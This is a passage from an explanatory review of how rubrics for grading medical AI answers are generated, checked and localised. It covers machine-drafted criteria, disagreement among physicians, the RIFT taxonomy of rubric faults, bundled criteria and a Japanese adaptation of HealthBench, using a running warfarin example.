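Wang and colleagues list their dependence on a limited number of human seeds as a limitation. They don't measure whether new rubrics repeat the seeds' omissions, but they could. For the warfarin question, the closest seed cases might be about a missed warfarin dose or a nosebleed, and their rubrics would suggest criteria on bleeding and when to seek help. If none of those rubrics dealt with painkillers, nothing in the examples would prompt the model to include paracetamol's effect on clotting tests.

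In one experiment, the researchers replaced the physicians' seeds with seeds from four language models, which other models then summarised and filtered. After equal amounts of training, the model scored 15.60 on HealthBench Hard, against 15.34 with the physicians' seeds. Expert seeds may matter less than expected, or a single benchmark score may be too coarse to show what they add. Producing seeds with language models used about 80 times as much computing as reusing HealthBench, so the researchers recommend it only for medical fields without expert rubrics.

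### Deriving criteria from medical evidence

A model that starts from medical sources doesn't need a similar seed case. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) use a chain of prompts to the language model Llama 3.3. The first prompt turns the user's question into three to five searches, which run only on approved medical websites. The next merges the five best passages into a summary that highlights warning signs and reasons to avoid a treatment.

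The model then breaks the summary into single medical facts. Separately, it uses the conversation to work out what the user needs, including instructions, a suitable tone and any important information that is missing. It writes a rubric from both lists, then audits it by adding missing points, removing unsupported ones and merging the rest. The process takes about 43 seconds per question.

#### Clinical Intent Alignment

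Chen, Maiga and colleagues tested their rubrics against ones that experts had written, using a measure they call Clinical Intent Alignment, or CIA. A language model first splits the expert rubric into single requirements. Another model then decides, for each requirement, whether the generated rubric as a whole implies it:

$$\text{CIA} = \frac{\text{expert requirements that the generated rubric implies}}{\text{all expert requirements}}$$

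CIA estimates coverage, using the expert rubric as a proxy for everything that matters. The researchers also report the reverse comparison, precision, which is the share of generated requirements that the expert rubric implies.

The warfarin rubric splits into about six requirements: warn against anti-inflammatory tablets, suggest paracetamol, limit the dose, mention clotting tests, name two warning signs and avoid calling ibuprofen safe. A generated rubric that implied the first, second and last would have a CIA of 3/6, or 50%. Its precision would be 30% if it contained ten requirements and the physician's rubric implied only three of them.

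Those invented numbers are close to the real ones. The researchers used 254 English conversations from HealthBench, along with LLMEval-Med, a Chinese test that draws on real clinical records and has expert checklists.

| How the rubric was made | CIA on HealthBench | CIA on LLMEval-Med | Precision on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all cases | 4.22% | 10.15% | 28.57% |
| Llama 3.3 in a single step | 6.28% | 13.74% | 30.43% |
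| GPT-4o in a single step | 40.84% | 28.75% | 28.00% |
| The full procedure, with Llama 3.3 | 50.20% | 31.90% | 29.24% |

The full procedure was clearly better than a single prompt to the same model. It also beat GPT-4o, though by only about three points on the Chinese test. It still missed half of what the experts required on HealthBench and about two thirds on LLMEval-Med, so a clinician who received one of these rubrics as a draft should expect important gaps.

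The precision figure is harder to interpret because the roughly 70% of generated requirements with no counterpart in the physicians' rubrics may include both valid points the physicians forgot and unnecessary items such as rest and ice. CIA also doesn't use weights, so missing a life-saving instruction counts the same as missing a remark about tone. The researchers describe the clinical severity scale behind the weights as heuristic, and they did not test how other weights would change the results.

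The procedure's coverage depended more on the step on the user's needs than on the step that splits the evidence into single facts. Removing the first lowered CIA by 14.60 points on HealthBench and 23.90 on LLMEval-Med, while removing the second lowered it by 0.40 and 5.18. It seems many of the experts' requirements concern the person asking, such as what they already know or have left out, and medical literature alone can't supply these.

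A second test checked whether the rubrics could help detect small but serious mistakes. GPT-4.1 took good reference answers and changed one clinical detail in each, for example by dropping a warning sign or making the situation seem less urgent. With the full procedure's rubrics, the grader preferred the original in 38.2% of pairs and rated the two equally in the other 61.8%. It preferred the original less often with GPT-4o's rubrics (30.4%) and with no rubric (18.5%). In most pairs, then, either the rubric had no criterion that covered the changed detail or the grader failed to detect the change.

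#### Starting from a guideline

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, restrict the evidence further. They start with one guideline on lung cancer and add the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one more layer. A language model then follows steps that resemble how guideline panels work:

1. It turns the question into a standard form that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome.
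2. It searches for evidence in order of strength, beginning with guidelines and moving through reviews and trials to observational studies.
3. If it finds too little, it widens the search, for instance to similar patients, but keeps any detail that affects safety.
4. It writes a summary and notes how certain the evidence is.
5. It extracts criteria from the summary, merges duplicates and records their sources.

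Positive criteria fall into three tiers, from "must-have" to "nice-to-have", and negative ones are sorted by potential harm. An answer that meets a negative criterion in the most severe tier scores zero. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, or about 18 per question.

Recording a source for each criterion lets a reviewer look up the passage instead of relying on memory. But a traceable rubric can still be incomplete. At least one factual question and one treatment question have no must-have criteria, while another question has 15. A rubric without any must-have criteria can't reward an answer for getting the central point right. Some questions also have no criterion for the most severe errors, so the rule that gives dangerous answers a score of zero can never apply to those questions.

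The paper reports 90% agreement with clinicians and a kappa of 0.77, but it is inconsistent about what these figures measure. The abstract links them to the quality of the questions, while the methods section describes a comparison between the automatic grader's judgements and those of five senior experts. The methods section is more detailed and probably right. If so, the figures show that the grader applies the criteria much as experts do, but not that the criteria are the right ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues say that human validation remains essential.

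### Deriving criteria from a physician's answer

For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) start from the advice a doctor gave. They collect cases every week from four online medical communities and keep those with a reply from a verified physician. One language model extracts the patient's story, the question and the advice. Another compares each piece of advice with medical sources, and the system discards the whole case if any piece contradicts those sources.

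A smaller model then writes the rubric. It assigns the case one main theme, such as emergency referral, and drops advice that doesn't fit the theme. It turns the remaining advice into criteria weighted from −10 to 10. For a stomach infection, one criterion could add points for identifying norovirus and another could subtract points for suggesting antibiotics. The set has 2,756 cases, with about six criteria each.

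Two physicians reviewed 292 criteria from 50 cases and judged 95.9% and 91.1% of them accurate and relevant. These are good results for a small model, but the physicians rated criteria that already existed, as in Wang and colleagues' check.

A rubric drawn from one doctor's reply is likely to have large gaps, because it can contain only what that doctor thought to write. In the Chinese test by Zheng and colleagues, physicians' answers met only about a third of the criteria that other physicians had written. LiveMedBench's evidence check removes wrong advice but can't add missing advice, and its theme filter removes more of what the doctor wrote. For example, if the model labelled the warfarin question as an emergency referral, it might keep the warning signs and drop the dose limit for paracetamol.

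### When later events leak into a rubric

A physician's reply contains only what the physician knew at the time, but a rubric writer may know more. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) splits each patient's hospital record at a random point in the stay. The model under test receives only the earlier part and must answer a question about what to do next. The language model that writes the rubric is also given the later part, so it can base the criteria on what the care team went on to do.

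This solves a problem, since hospital decisions rarely come with an answer key, but it can also let hindsight into the criteria. Suppose a patient has back pain and fever, and a scan two days later finds an abscess near the spine. A fair criterion would require the answer to recommend an urgent scan. Requiring it to diagnose the abscess would penalise a sensible doctor for not knowing the scan result in advance.

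The rubric writer's prompt prohibited any mention of later events, but a small number of criteria quoted them word for word. Such quotations are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to spot a criterion that only makes sense to someone who knows the outcome, like the one on the abscess. The reviewing clinicians may have had trouble spotting these criteria because their screen also showed the later events and a reference answer.

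A more basic problem is that the team's actions may not have been correct. Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, which removes many cases where care may have gone wrong. But patients often recover despite an unnecessary test or a second-best drug, and a rubric could turn either into a requirement.

### Padding, pruning and fallback rubrics

Language models seem to add criteria more readily than they leave them out, and their instructions often encourage this. Nagar and colleagues' prompt requires at least one criterion for each of five core dimensions, but then allows the writer to skip the instruction-following dimension if the question doesn't need it. A model that obeys the first rule will write a filler criterion for a case with no special instructions.

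The negative criteria in the same study give the clearest evidence of poor selection. Four physicians who reviewed the rubrics kept 89.1% of all the machine-written criteria as relevant, but only 27 of the 71 negative ones (38%). Many of the rejected negative criteria may have described errors that were unlikely or harmless for that patient. A team that keeps such criteria risks deducting points for the wrong reasons.

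Repetition within a single rubric appears to be less common. One of the physicians pointed out two duplicate criteria in the whole set, and Nagar and colleagues have since added a step to remove duplicates. Wang and colleagues found no near-copies within a case, although they again compared only the wording.

Automatic pruning can remove important criteria. In some experiments, Wang and colleagues dropped criteria that the model in training already met in at least three quarters of its attempts, because it had little left to learn from them. This cut the number of criteria from 25,020 to 14,411 and barely changed the final score. The method is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it selects criteria by difficulty, not importance. If the model usually warned warfarin patients about ibuprofen, pruning would remove that criterion, and the model would no longer lose points if it stopped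 giving the warning.

Automated systems also need a fallback for failures. When Nagar and colleagues' program can't read a generated rubric, it uses a standard set of six criteria, the heaviest of which gives +10 for identifying the answer "with clinical accuracy". This is in effect a uniform rubric, and a team that falls back on one should at least mark the affected cases, so that nobody unknowingly combines those scores with the rest.

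### What the evidence leaves to clinicians

Clinicians are still most clearly needed to find missing points, but not every clinician does this. The four physicians in Nagar and colleagues' study could add, reword, reorder or reject criteria. They completed 230 reviews, in which one of them, an orthopaedic surgeon, added all 30 new criteria and made 33 of the 38 wording changes. The surgeon's additions included examining the patient first, taking account of recent spinal surgery and preventing blood clots.

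The answer under review already met 25 of those 30 criteria, so the model had given good advice that could not earn credit under the original rubric.

The two family physicians, by contrast, added and reworded nothing in 127 reviews. Their rubrics may have been more complete, or they may have seen their task as approving the list. A team that judges rubrics by counting edits would rate the rubrics as excellent in either case. Comparing a sample of drafts with lists that clinicians had written beforehand would help show which explanation is right.

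Weights also need a clinician's attention, because hardly anyone has tested the ones that language models assign. Nagar and colleagues' physicians could reorder the criteria but not change their points. They reordered them often, and an accuracy criterion ended up first in 96.1% of the family physicians' reviews. The rankings show what the physicians considered most important, but not whether it should count for twice as much as the next criterion or ten times as much. The other teams' reviewers checked whether criteria were relevant, accurate or in the right dimension. Until someone compares machine-assigned weights with clinicians' own, a physician should set the heaviest ones, both for dangerous advice and for actions an answer must include.

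Clinicians also have to choose the material the model works from. For seed rubrics, they have to look for kinds of patients and questions that the existing set lacks, since more examples of common complaints will do little to help with rare ones. For guidelines, they have to check that the recommendations are current and suit the place where the patient lives. For hospital records, someone has to read each criterion without seeing later events and judge whether a careful doctor could have met it at the time.

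Language models can do much of the remaining work. They can search the literature, attach sources, draft criteria in a consistent form and flag likely duplicates. A clinician can check this work faster than do it. A model can also suggest which weak criteria to delete, but the physicians rejected most of the negative criteria, which suggests that a clinician should read every criterion that takes points away.

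## Where physicians disagree

Physicians can disagree over which criteria belong in a rubric, how many points each is worth, and whether an answer meets a criterion. On the warfarin question, one physician might keep a criterion about recent falls that another would drop. Both might want the answer to mention clotting tests, but one would give that 4 points and the other 8. And if an answer says to "go easy on ibuprofen", one might count that as a warning and the other might not.

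Most published figures cover only disagreement over whether an answer meets a criterion, because that kind is the easiest to measure. Researchers give two physicians the same answer and the same criterion, then compare their verdicts. Since the criteria and weights are already fixed, this comparison doesn't show whether the two physicians would have written the same rubric.

### When two clinicians write separate rubrics

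Shah and colleagues provide rare evidence on disagreement over criteria and weights. For each of their 823 cases, two clinicians independently wrote a rubric. One language model graded ten chart notes per case on both rubrics, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings. The model's scores barely changed when it graded the same note again, so the differences between rankings came almost entirely from the rubrics.

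The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a form of rank correlation. The median was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of the note-writing software. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means two rubrics put three out of four pairs of notes in the same order. The median fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three versions because the notes had improved so much that most scored near the maximum, leaving few differences to rank them by. The clinicians can't have caused the fall, since their rubrics stayed the same.

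These figures combine disagreement over criteria with disagreement over weights. They may also understate both, because two rubrics can rank notes identically while giving credit for different things.

There is even less evidence on weights alone. Chen, Sun and colleagues complain that HealthBench's rubrics weight each criterion without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. If one physician gives a criterion 4 points and another gives it 8, and neither explains why, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the danger to the patient or just use the scale differently.

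### The HealthBench verdicts

OpenAI's check of its automatic grader produced far more data on verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the check's 60,896 verdicts, which came from 186 physicians applying the 34 consensus criteria. They counted each pairing of one answer with one criterion as a case, which gave 29,511 cases. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of these. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

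Overall, 77% of the verdicts were "met". Two people who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians disagreed only about a third less often than that.

Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to work out why some verdicts are "met" and others "not met". The model treats each verdict as the sum of an overall average, adjustments for the physician and the criterion, and a residual for whatever remains.

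| Source | Share of variance in verdicts | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more readily than others, across all the answers they grade |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else, including differences between answers and physicians' differing views of the same answer |

The physician's share is small because most physicians are about equally strict. A typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts is within about 7 percentage points of the average, while the rates for criteria typically vary by about 17 percentage points. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a team would gain little by replacing harsh or lenient graders.

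The 81.8% residual variance includes differences between the answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the answer. Suppose two physicians grade ten answers on one criterion, and both mark the same five as met. The model would put all the variance in the residual, even though the physicians never disagree.

The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. When pairs of physicians disagree about 22% of the time, disagreement accounts for 0.11 (half of 0.22) of the total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, about 60% of the variance in verdicts comes from physicians judging the same answer differently, and a little over 20% from real differences between answers.

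Some of that 60% may come from carelessness or chance rather than considered disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. When a biopsy showed atypia, a borderline finding, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

It is also hard to predict which cases will divide physicians. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variance in verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a clear difference. Models given a numerical representation of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

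#### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Missing information is the clearest clue to why physicians disagree. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which covered 8,526 of the cases. The graders disagreed 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty, 13.4% when the medicine itself was unsettled, and 28.0% when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Compared with cases without uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 1.01 times as high for unsettled medicine and 2.55 times as high for missing context or ambiguous wording.

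It may seem odd that physicians do not disagree most where the evidence is weak. A likely explanation is that two physicians can agree that an answer is uncertain without agreeing on the best treatment. When a message leaves out the patient's age or other medicines, however, each physician may imagine a different patient.

The labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That figure measures how well they predict which individual cases will divide physicians, and physicians agree on most cases with missing context. Filling in that context could still reduce disagreement in those cases from about 19% to the 13% seen elsewhere, or by nearly a third. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the missing context causes the whole difference. The conversations may also differ in which criteria the physicians had to apply.

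#### Shared and case-specific criteria

These results cover only the 34 shared criteria, not the ones that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Physicians might disagree more on those, since OpenAI didn't select them for agreement, or less, because a criterion such as "gives a limit of no more than 4 grams in 24 hours" leaves little room for interpretation.

The Chinese test by Zheng and colleagues gives some support to the more hopeful view. Two groups of physicians separately gave 82,500 verdicts on whether answers from 11 models met the criteria for 250 cases. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models. On HealthBench's shared criteria, agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. The two tests used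 different physicians, answers and procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Zheng and colleagues found that the physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A rubric writer can prevent some of this disagreement by stating whether an implied point counts.

### When broad criteria hide differences of principle

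Individual physicians can matter far more than the 2.4% suggests. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated eight qualities of 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was only 0.087 to 0.295 out of 1, depending on the quality. They disagreed more on answers about suicide and hallucinations than on answers about attention-deficit disorder.

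The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for this. A colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

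The two psychiatrists' verdicts differ because they disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric. If it had separate criteria for "states that it is an AI, not a professional" and "suggests professional help", they could probably agree on which answers met each one. They would still disagree about whether to include the first criterion and how much it should count, but the rubric would make the source of their disagreement clear. The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common each view is.

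*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published by Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues in October 2026, describes a tool with similarly broad headings. Clinicians rate ten domains, including accuracy, safety and empathy, on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Fifteen clinicians tested OMNI on 250 items, including answers to patients, medical images and letters between doctors, and produced 9,600 ratings.

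Pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. Agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6% when the researchers merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", so much of the disagreement was about how good or bad an output was. On the task with the lowest agreement, about four in ten pairs still differed over whether the output was acceptable or whether the domain applied at all.

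The clinicians didn't regard the list of domains as settled either. Nine of the 15 thought some projects might need to leave domains out, and 12 saw value in adding others for certain projects.

### Perfect agreement on an untested rubric

Physicians can also agree completely on verdicts even when the rubric itself is open to dispute. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, for example, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease and asked which kidney-protecting drugs were missing from each patient's treatment.

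One kidney specialist designed the criteria, produced the cases and reference answers with the help of a language model, and graded the models' answers. A second specialist graded the answers for 20 of the cases. The two agreed on all 88 decisions about missing drugs (kappa = 1.000), but both had the reference answers while they graded. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement shows only that specialists can apply the rubric consistently and doesn't validate the rubric.

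One criterion, about RAS inhibitors, was open to dispute. These drugs lower blood pressure and can slow kidney damage. The criterion applied to 20 patients whose kidney function had fallen below 15 on the standard scale, which counts as kidney failure, and it marked a model wrong for not suggesting that the patient start a RAS inhibitor. The international KDIGO guideline recommends starting these drugs only at higher levels of kidney function. The researchers deliberately went beyond the guideline to see how models behave where it gives no clear direction, and they didn't give the models the criterion.

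The models found 80.0% to 97.1% of all the missing drugs when the count included those 20 patients' missing RAS inhibitors, and 96.5% to 100% when it didn't. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from one criterion that the guideline doesn't support.

The models' answers also included reasons for leaving the drug out. GPT-5.4's answers suggested it for all 11 of these patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the 9 who were, explaining that slowing kidney damage is no longer the aim once dialysis has begun. Many kidney specialists might agree. A reader could not tell any of this from the kappa of 1.000 alone.

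### Responses to disagreement

Discussion, voting or adjudication can force a consensus, giving each case a single verdict that is convenient for publishing scores and for training. But the experts may not fully agree with that verdict. For the 23 experts who refined OMNI, consensus meant that nobody raised a substantive objection in the third round, and Cornelisse and colleagues concede that silence or deference may have passed for agreement. Voting also needs more than two graders, the number most HealthBench cases had, because a one-to-one split has no majority.

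Averaging scores is worse when experts hold different principles. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is a 3 that neither would defend. A high average can also hide how little experts agree. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, experts rated AI answers favourably 65% to 79% of the time on four qualities, but they did not agree on which answers were better (the intraclass correlations were between −0.18 and 0.05).

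Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement among physicians and learning from it. If three of five physicians say that an answer meets a criterion, a team can record 60% instead of "met". Readers can then distinguish a model that made a clear mistake from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. The team can still assign a single verdict as well. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that combining several physicians' verdicts settled most labels while keeping a record of the disagreement.

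Scoring an answer by the share of physicians who approve of it adds the cost of extra graders and gives a careless verdict as much weight as a considered one. If two of five physicians think an answer mishandles a suicide risk, it seems better to ask them why than to give the answer 60% of the points.

Tying criteria to guidelines helps most with disagreement over which medical claims belong in a rubric. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical criterion to a passage in an approved document and records details such as the document's version, the patients it covers and the region where it applies. A physician who objects to a criterion can look up the passage.

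Guidelines support most of the criteria in HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, classifies all 1,135 criteria. A language model did most of the matching, with some manual checks. The paper classifies 150 criteria as non-medical, such as those about formatting. Of the other 985, guidelines supported 881 (89%), contradicted 28 and didn't cover 67. For the last 9, the guideline noted a lack of consensus or evidence. A contradiction doesn't prove the physician wrong, because the guideline may be out of date or unsuited to where the patient lives.

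A supporting passage shows that a claim is sound, but physicians would still have to decide whether an answer to this particular patient must include it and whether it is worth 3 points or 10. In the kidney study, though, a check against the guideline would have identified the disputed criterion immediately.

The HealthBench results suggest that supplying missing context could reduce physicians' disagreement over verdicts. A team could give the missing details to the graders and leave the user's message unchanged. Adding them to the message would stop the test from measuring whether a model notices that they are missing, which models often fail to do. For the warfarin question, the team might tell graders to assume that the user has no liver disease, takes no other medicines and hasn't fallen recently, so that both physicians judge the answer for the same patient.

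It is unclear how much this would help in practice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians first mark which answer-criterion pairs are affected by missing context, because the existing labels apply to whole conversations.

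## Badly written, contradictory and locally wrong criteria

Physicians sometimes disagree about an answer because a criterion is faulty. Other faults cause no disagreement. If a rubric deducts 8 points for good first-aid advice, every careful grader will deduct them. Checking the graders' verdicts won't reveal such a fault, so someone has to examine the criteria.

### Nine kinds of fault

Aich and colleagues sort rubric faults into nine kinds in a list called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy). Experts criticised 85 rubrics over four rounds. A language model grouped their first comments into candidate faults, which the experts then revised. The experts stopped when further rubrics produced no new kinds. The rubrics came from general collections, not medical ones, so the examples below illustrate the faults with the warfarin patient with the sore knee.

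| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the bleeding risk well" | Graders have to decide what counts as "well" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives a safe limit for paracetamol" | The grader has to supply the limit |
| Non-atomic | "Suggests paracetamol, gives a daily limit and mentions clotting tests" | An answer with two of the three points earns nothing |
| Rigid | "Recommends 500 mg of paracetamol every six hours" | Other doses are also safe |
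| Misaligned | "Tells the user to call 911 if bleeding starts" | The user may not live in the United States |
| Redundant | "Warns against ibuprofen" and "Says that ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin" | One warning earns points twice |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten precautions" | Padding earns full marks |

The other two kinds are miscalibrated weighting, where minor criteria carry too many points, and missing criteria, where no criterion covers an important requirement. A non-atomic criterion is also called a bundled criterion because it contains several requirements but gets a single verdict.

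RIFT has no category for two criteria that contradict each other. Its rules for annotators mention a "Self-Contradictory" label, but that label isn't one of its nine categories. This gap matters for medical rubrics, which often combine the work of several physicians.

### How common the faults are

In *Are We Grading Properly?* (September 2026), Dixit and Hosseini applied RIFT to three clinical tests: HealthBench Professional, LiveMedBench and MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 mental health conversations in eleven languages. They used an earlier version of the taxonomy, which has eight kinds of fault and treats misaligned and rigid criteria as one.

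Language models did the fault-finding. On the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, Dixit and Hosseini compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a majority vote of five automatic judges:

| Fault | Share of criteria flagged by GPT-5.4 | Share flagged by at least three of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective language | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% |
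| Ungrounded verification | 23.3% | 20.6% |

These figures are too uncertain to quote as fault rates, because the judges often disagreed about which criteria were faulty (average kappa 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault). The same models agreed closely when they graded answers (0.74 to 0.88), so they seem to apply criteria much more consistently than they identify faulty ones.

The figure for misaligned or rigid criteria is probably much too high. When Aich and colleagues inserted known faults into rubrics and asked a strong language model to name them, the model answered correctly 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound, and two thirds of its "misaligned" labels were wrong. A majority vote doesn't help if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

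Medicine may make the problem worse. RIFT counts a criterion as rigid if it imposes narrow requirements that the user neither requested nor implied. The warfarin patient asked only which painkiller to buy, so a judge with little clinical sense might flag the criterion on warning signs as rigid, even though a good pharmacist would mention those signs.

Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that no human annotators checked the rates. Their results still suggest that a fair number of physician-written criteria have faults, but a physician would need to review a sample to say how many.

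### Splitting bundled criteria

The second half of the study is stronger because it measures how bundling changes scores. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion into its parts and divided the points equally among them. The same grader then regraded the same answers. They did this both for bundles that require all the listed items and for bundles that require at least one.

Suppose a 6-point criterion with two parts, A and B, is split into two criteria worth 3 points each. An "A and B" criterion might be "suggests paracetamol and gives a daily limit". An "A or B" criterion might be "names black stools or blood in the urine as a warning sign".

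| Parts the answer contains | "A and B" before | "A and B" after | "A or B" before | "A or B" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The score changes only for answers that include just one of the two parts. An answer that suggests paracetamol without a limit gains 3 points, and one that mentions black stools but not blood in the urine loses 3. In a rubric with 25 positive points, each change shifts the score by 0.12. A more lenient grader would have raised both scores, so the opposite shifts are good evidence that the bundling caused them.

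That is what happened on HealthBench Professional. Splitting the "or" criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the answers and the grader. Splitting the "and" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. (The paper's abstract gives 15.9 as the largest shift, which is true only of the "or" criteria.)

The effect on the whole test was much smaller. Splitting all the bundles lowered the average scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and didn't change their order under either grader. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model on fewer conversations, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one of the graders. A developer who wants to know which model is better can therefore mostly ignore bundling, unless the models are nearly tied. Bundling matters more to someone who has set a minimum score or wants to know how a model did on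 a particular case.

On LiveMedBench, splitting "or" bundles shifted scores by less than one point, partly because few answers met exactly one of the alternatives. On MentalHealthBench, splitting generally raised scores because 53% of the "or" bundles were negative criteria, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. Splitting a negative criterion reduces the deduction when an answer makes only one of the listed errors.

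Splitting a penalty isn't always an improvement. Suppose the warfarin rubric deducts 10 points for saying that ibuprofen or naproxen tablets are safe. Splitting this into two 5-point penalties would halve the deduction for an answer that calls only ibuprofen safe, although either drug alone can cause a serious bleed in a patient taking warfarin.

Dixit and Hosseini accept that a rubric writer may have meant "at least one of", but they still advise writing bundled requirements as separate criteria. That seems right for independent requirements, but true alternatives, such as two equally good treatments, should stay in one criterion, joined by "or".

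Small differences in wording can also change what a criterion requires. HealthBench's grading instructions, reproduced by Hisada and colleagues, say that an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion but need not include every example after "such as", "for example" or "including". "Names warning signs, such as black stools and blood in the urine" is therefore easier to meet than "names black stools and blood in the urine". A criterion writer who doesn't know this rule could easily set a stricter or looser requirement than they intended.

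### Adapting HealthBench for Japan

A criterion can be clear, atomic and correct where its author works, yet wrong for a patient in another country. Hisada and colleagues examined this problem in JHealthBench-L, their Japanese version of HealthBench, released in November 2026. It contains 79 conversations with patients and other members of the public, and 1,022 criteria. They built it in four stages:

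1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese. The researchers kept this plain translation as a baseline and selected 300 candidate cases.
2. GPT-5.5 then searched Japanese medical and government sources and proposed local wording for each criterion, with citations. For example, it replaced foreign emergency numbers with 119, the number for an ambulance in Japan.
3. Five specialists reviewed 80 of the cases. For each criterion, a specialist could accept the proposal, return to the plain translation, write a new version or delete it.
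4. Two other physicians checked each case without knowing who or what had written each criterion. The research team, including physicians, settled the remaining questions and dropped one case, a request to translate English into French.

The specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4%. In the last stage, both reviewers approved 93.6% without changes. That is encouraging, but some faults probably got through. The reviewers were checking text that a specialist had already approved, and the plan allowed each of them 15 minutes per case to check about 13 criteria and grade an answer on them.

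The researchers planned one hour of physicians' time per case for the whole process, whereas Zheng and colleagues needed at least eight hours to write a case and its rubric from scratch.

#### Faults inherited from HealthBench

The reviewers flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from the original HealthBench rubrics. Some of these rubrics contradicted themselves because they combined criteria from several physicians who disagreed, and nobody had reconciled the criteria.

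In one case, a breastfeeding user with postpartum depression takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and asks how to feel less groggy. One criterion gives +7 for suggesting a split or skipped dose when fatigue builds up. Another gives −10 for recommending such changes without telling the user to consult a psychiatrist first. An answer that only suggests skipping a dose meets both, for a net −3. Adding "always ask your doctor first" avoids the −10 but could meet a third criterion, which deducts 8 points for saying that dose changes always require seeing a healthcare provider. The same rubric gives +5 for suggesting caffeine and −9 for recommending more of it.

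The team resolved the caffeine conflict by adding a safe daily amount. They also changed the +7 criterion to −10 after a reviewer objected that changing an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. Fixing a contradiction one criterion at a time can easily create a duplicate. In this case, the original −10 criterion appears to have stayed, so an answer that suggests skipping a dose without consulting anyone would now lose 20 points for one piece of advice.

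Other rubrics had criteria with the wrong sign. One deducted 8 points for telling a user what to do while waiting for an ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain. Another gave 10 points to an answer that "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines", although that statement is correct. The same rubric gave 2 points for saying that the mix can cure them.

One criterion, worth −7, was unfinished and read "Uses heavily technical terms like." A rubric on leg cramps gave +9 and +10 for two pieces of advice about seeking care, then −9 and −10 for leaving out the same advice. The team deleted the two negative criteria as duplicates.

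The team also kept some doubtful criteria. "The response has no factually incorrect information" appears in eight of the 79 rubrics. One reviewer called it impossible to grade and proposed deleting it, but the team kept it at +5. *Position* gives some support to this objection. It examined HealthBench's own check of its grader and reports that pairs of physicians gave different verdicts on factual accuracy in 1,258 of 5,105 cases, or about 25%.

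#### What physicians fixed in the machine drafts

GPT-5.5 was good at replacing names, numbers and institutions, and the final version kept 82.4% of the model's substantive changes exactly as proposed. But it added too much. The criteria it edited or adapted were typically 15% longer than the plain translation, and some contained new requirements that nobody had asked for.

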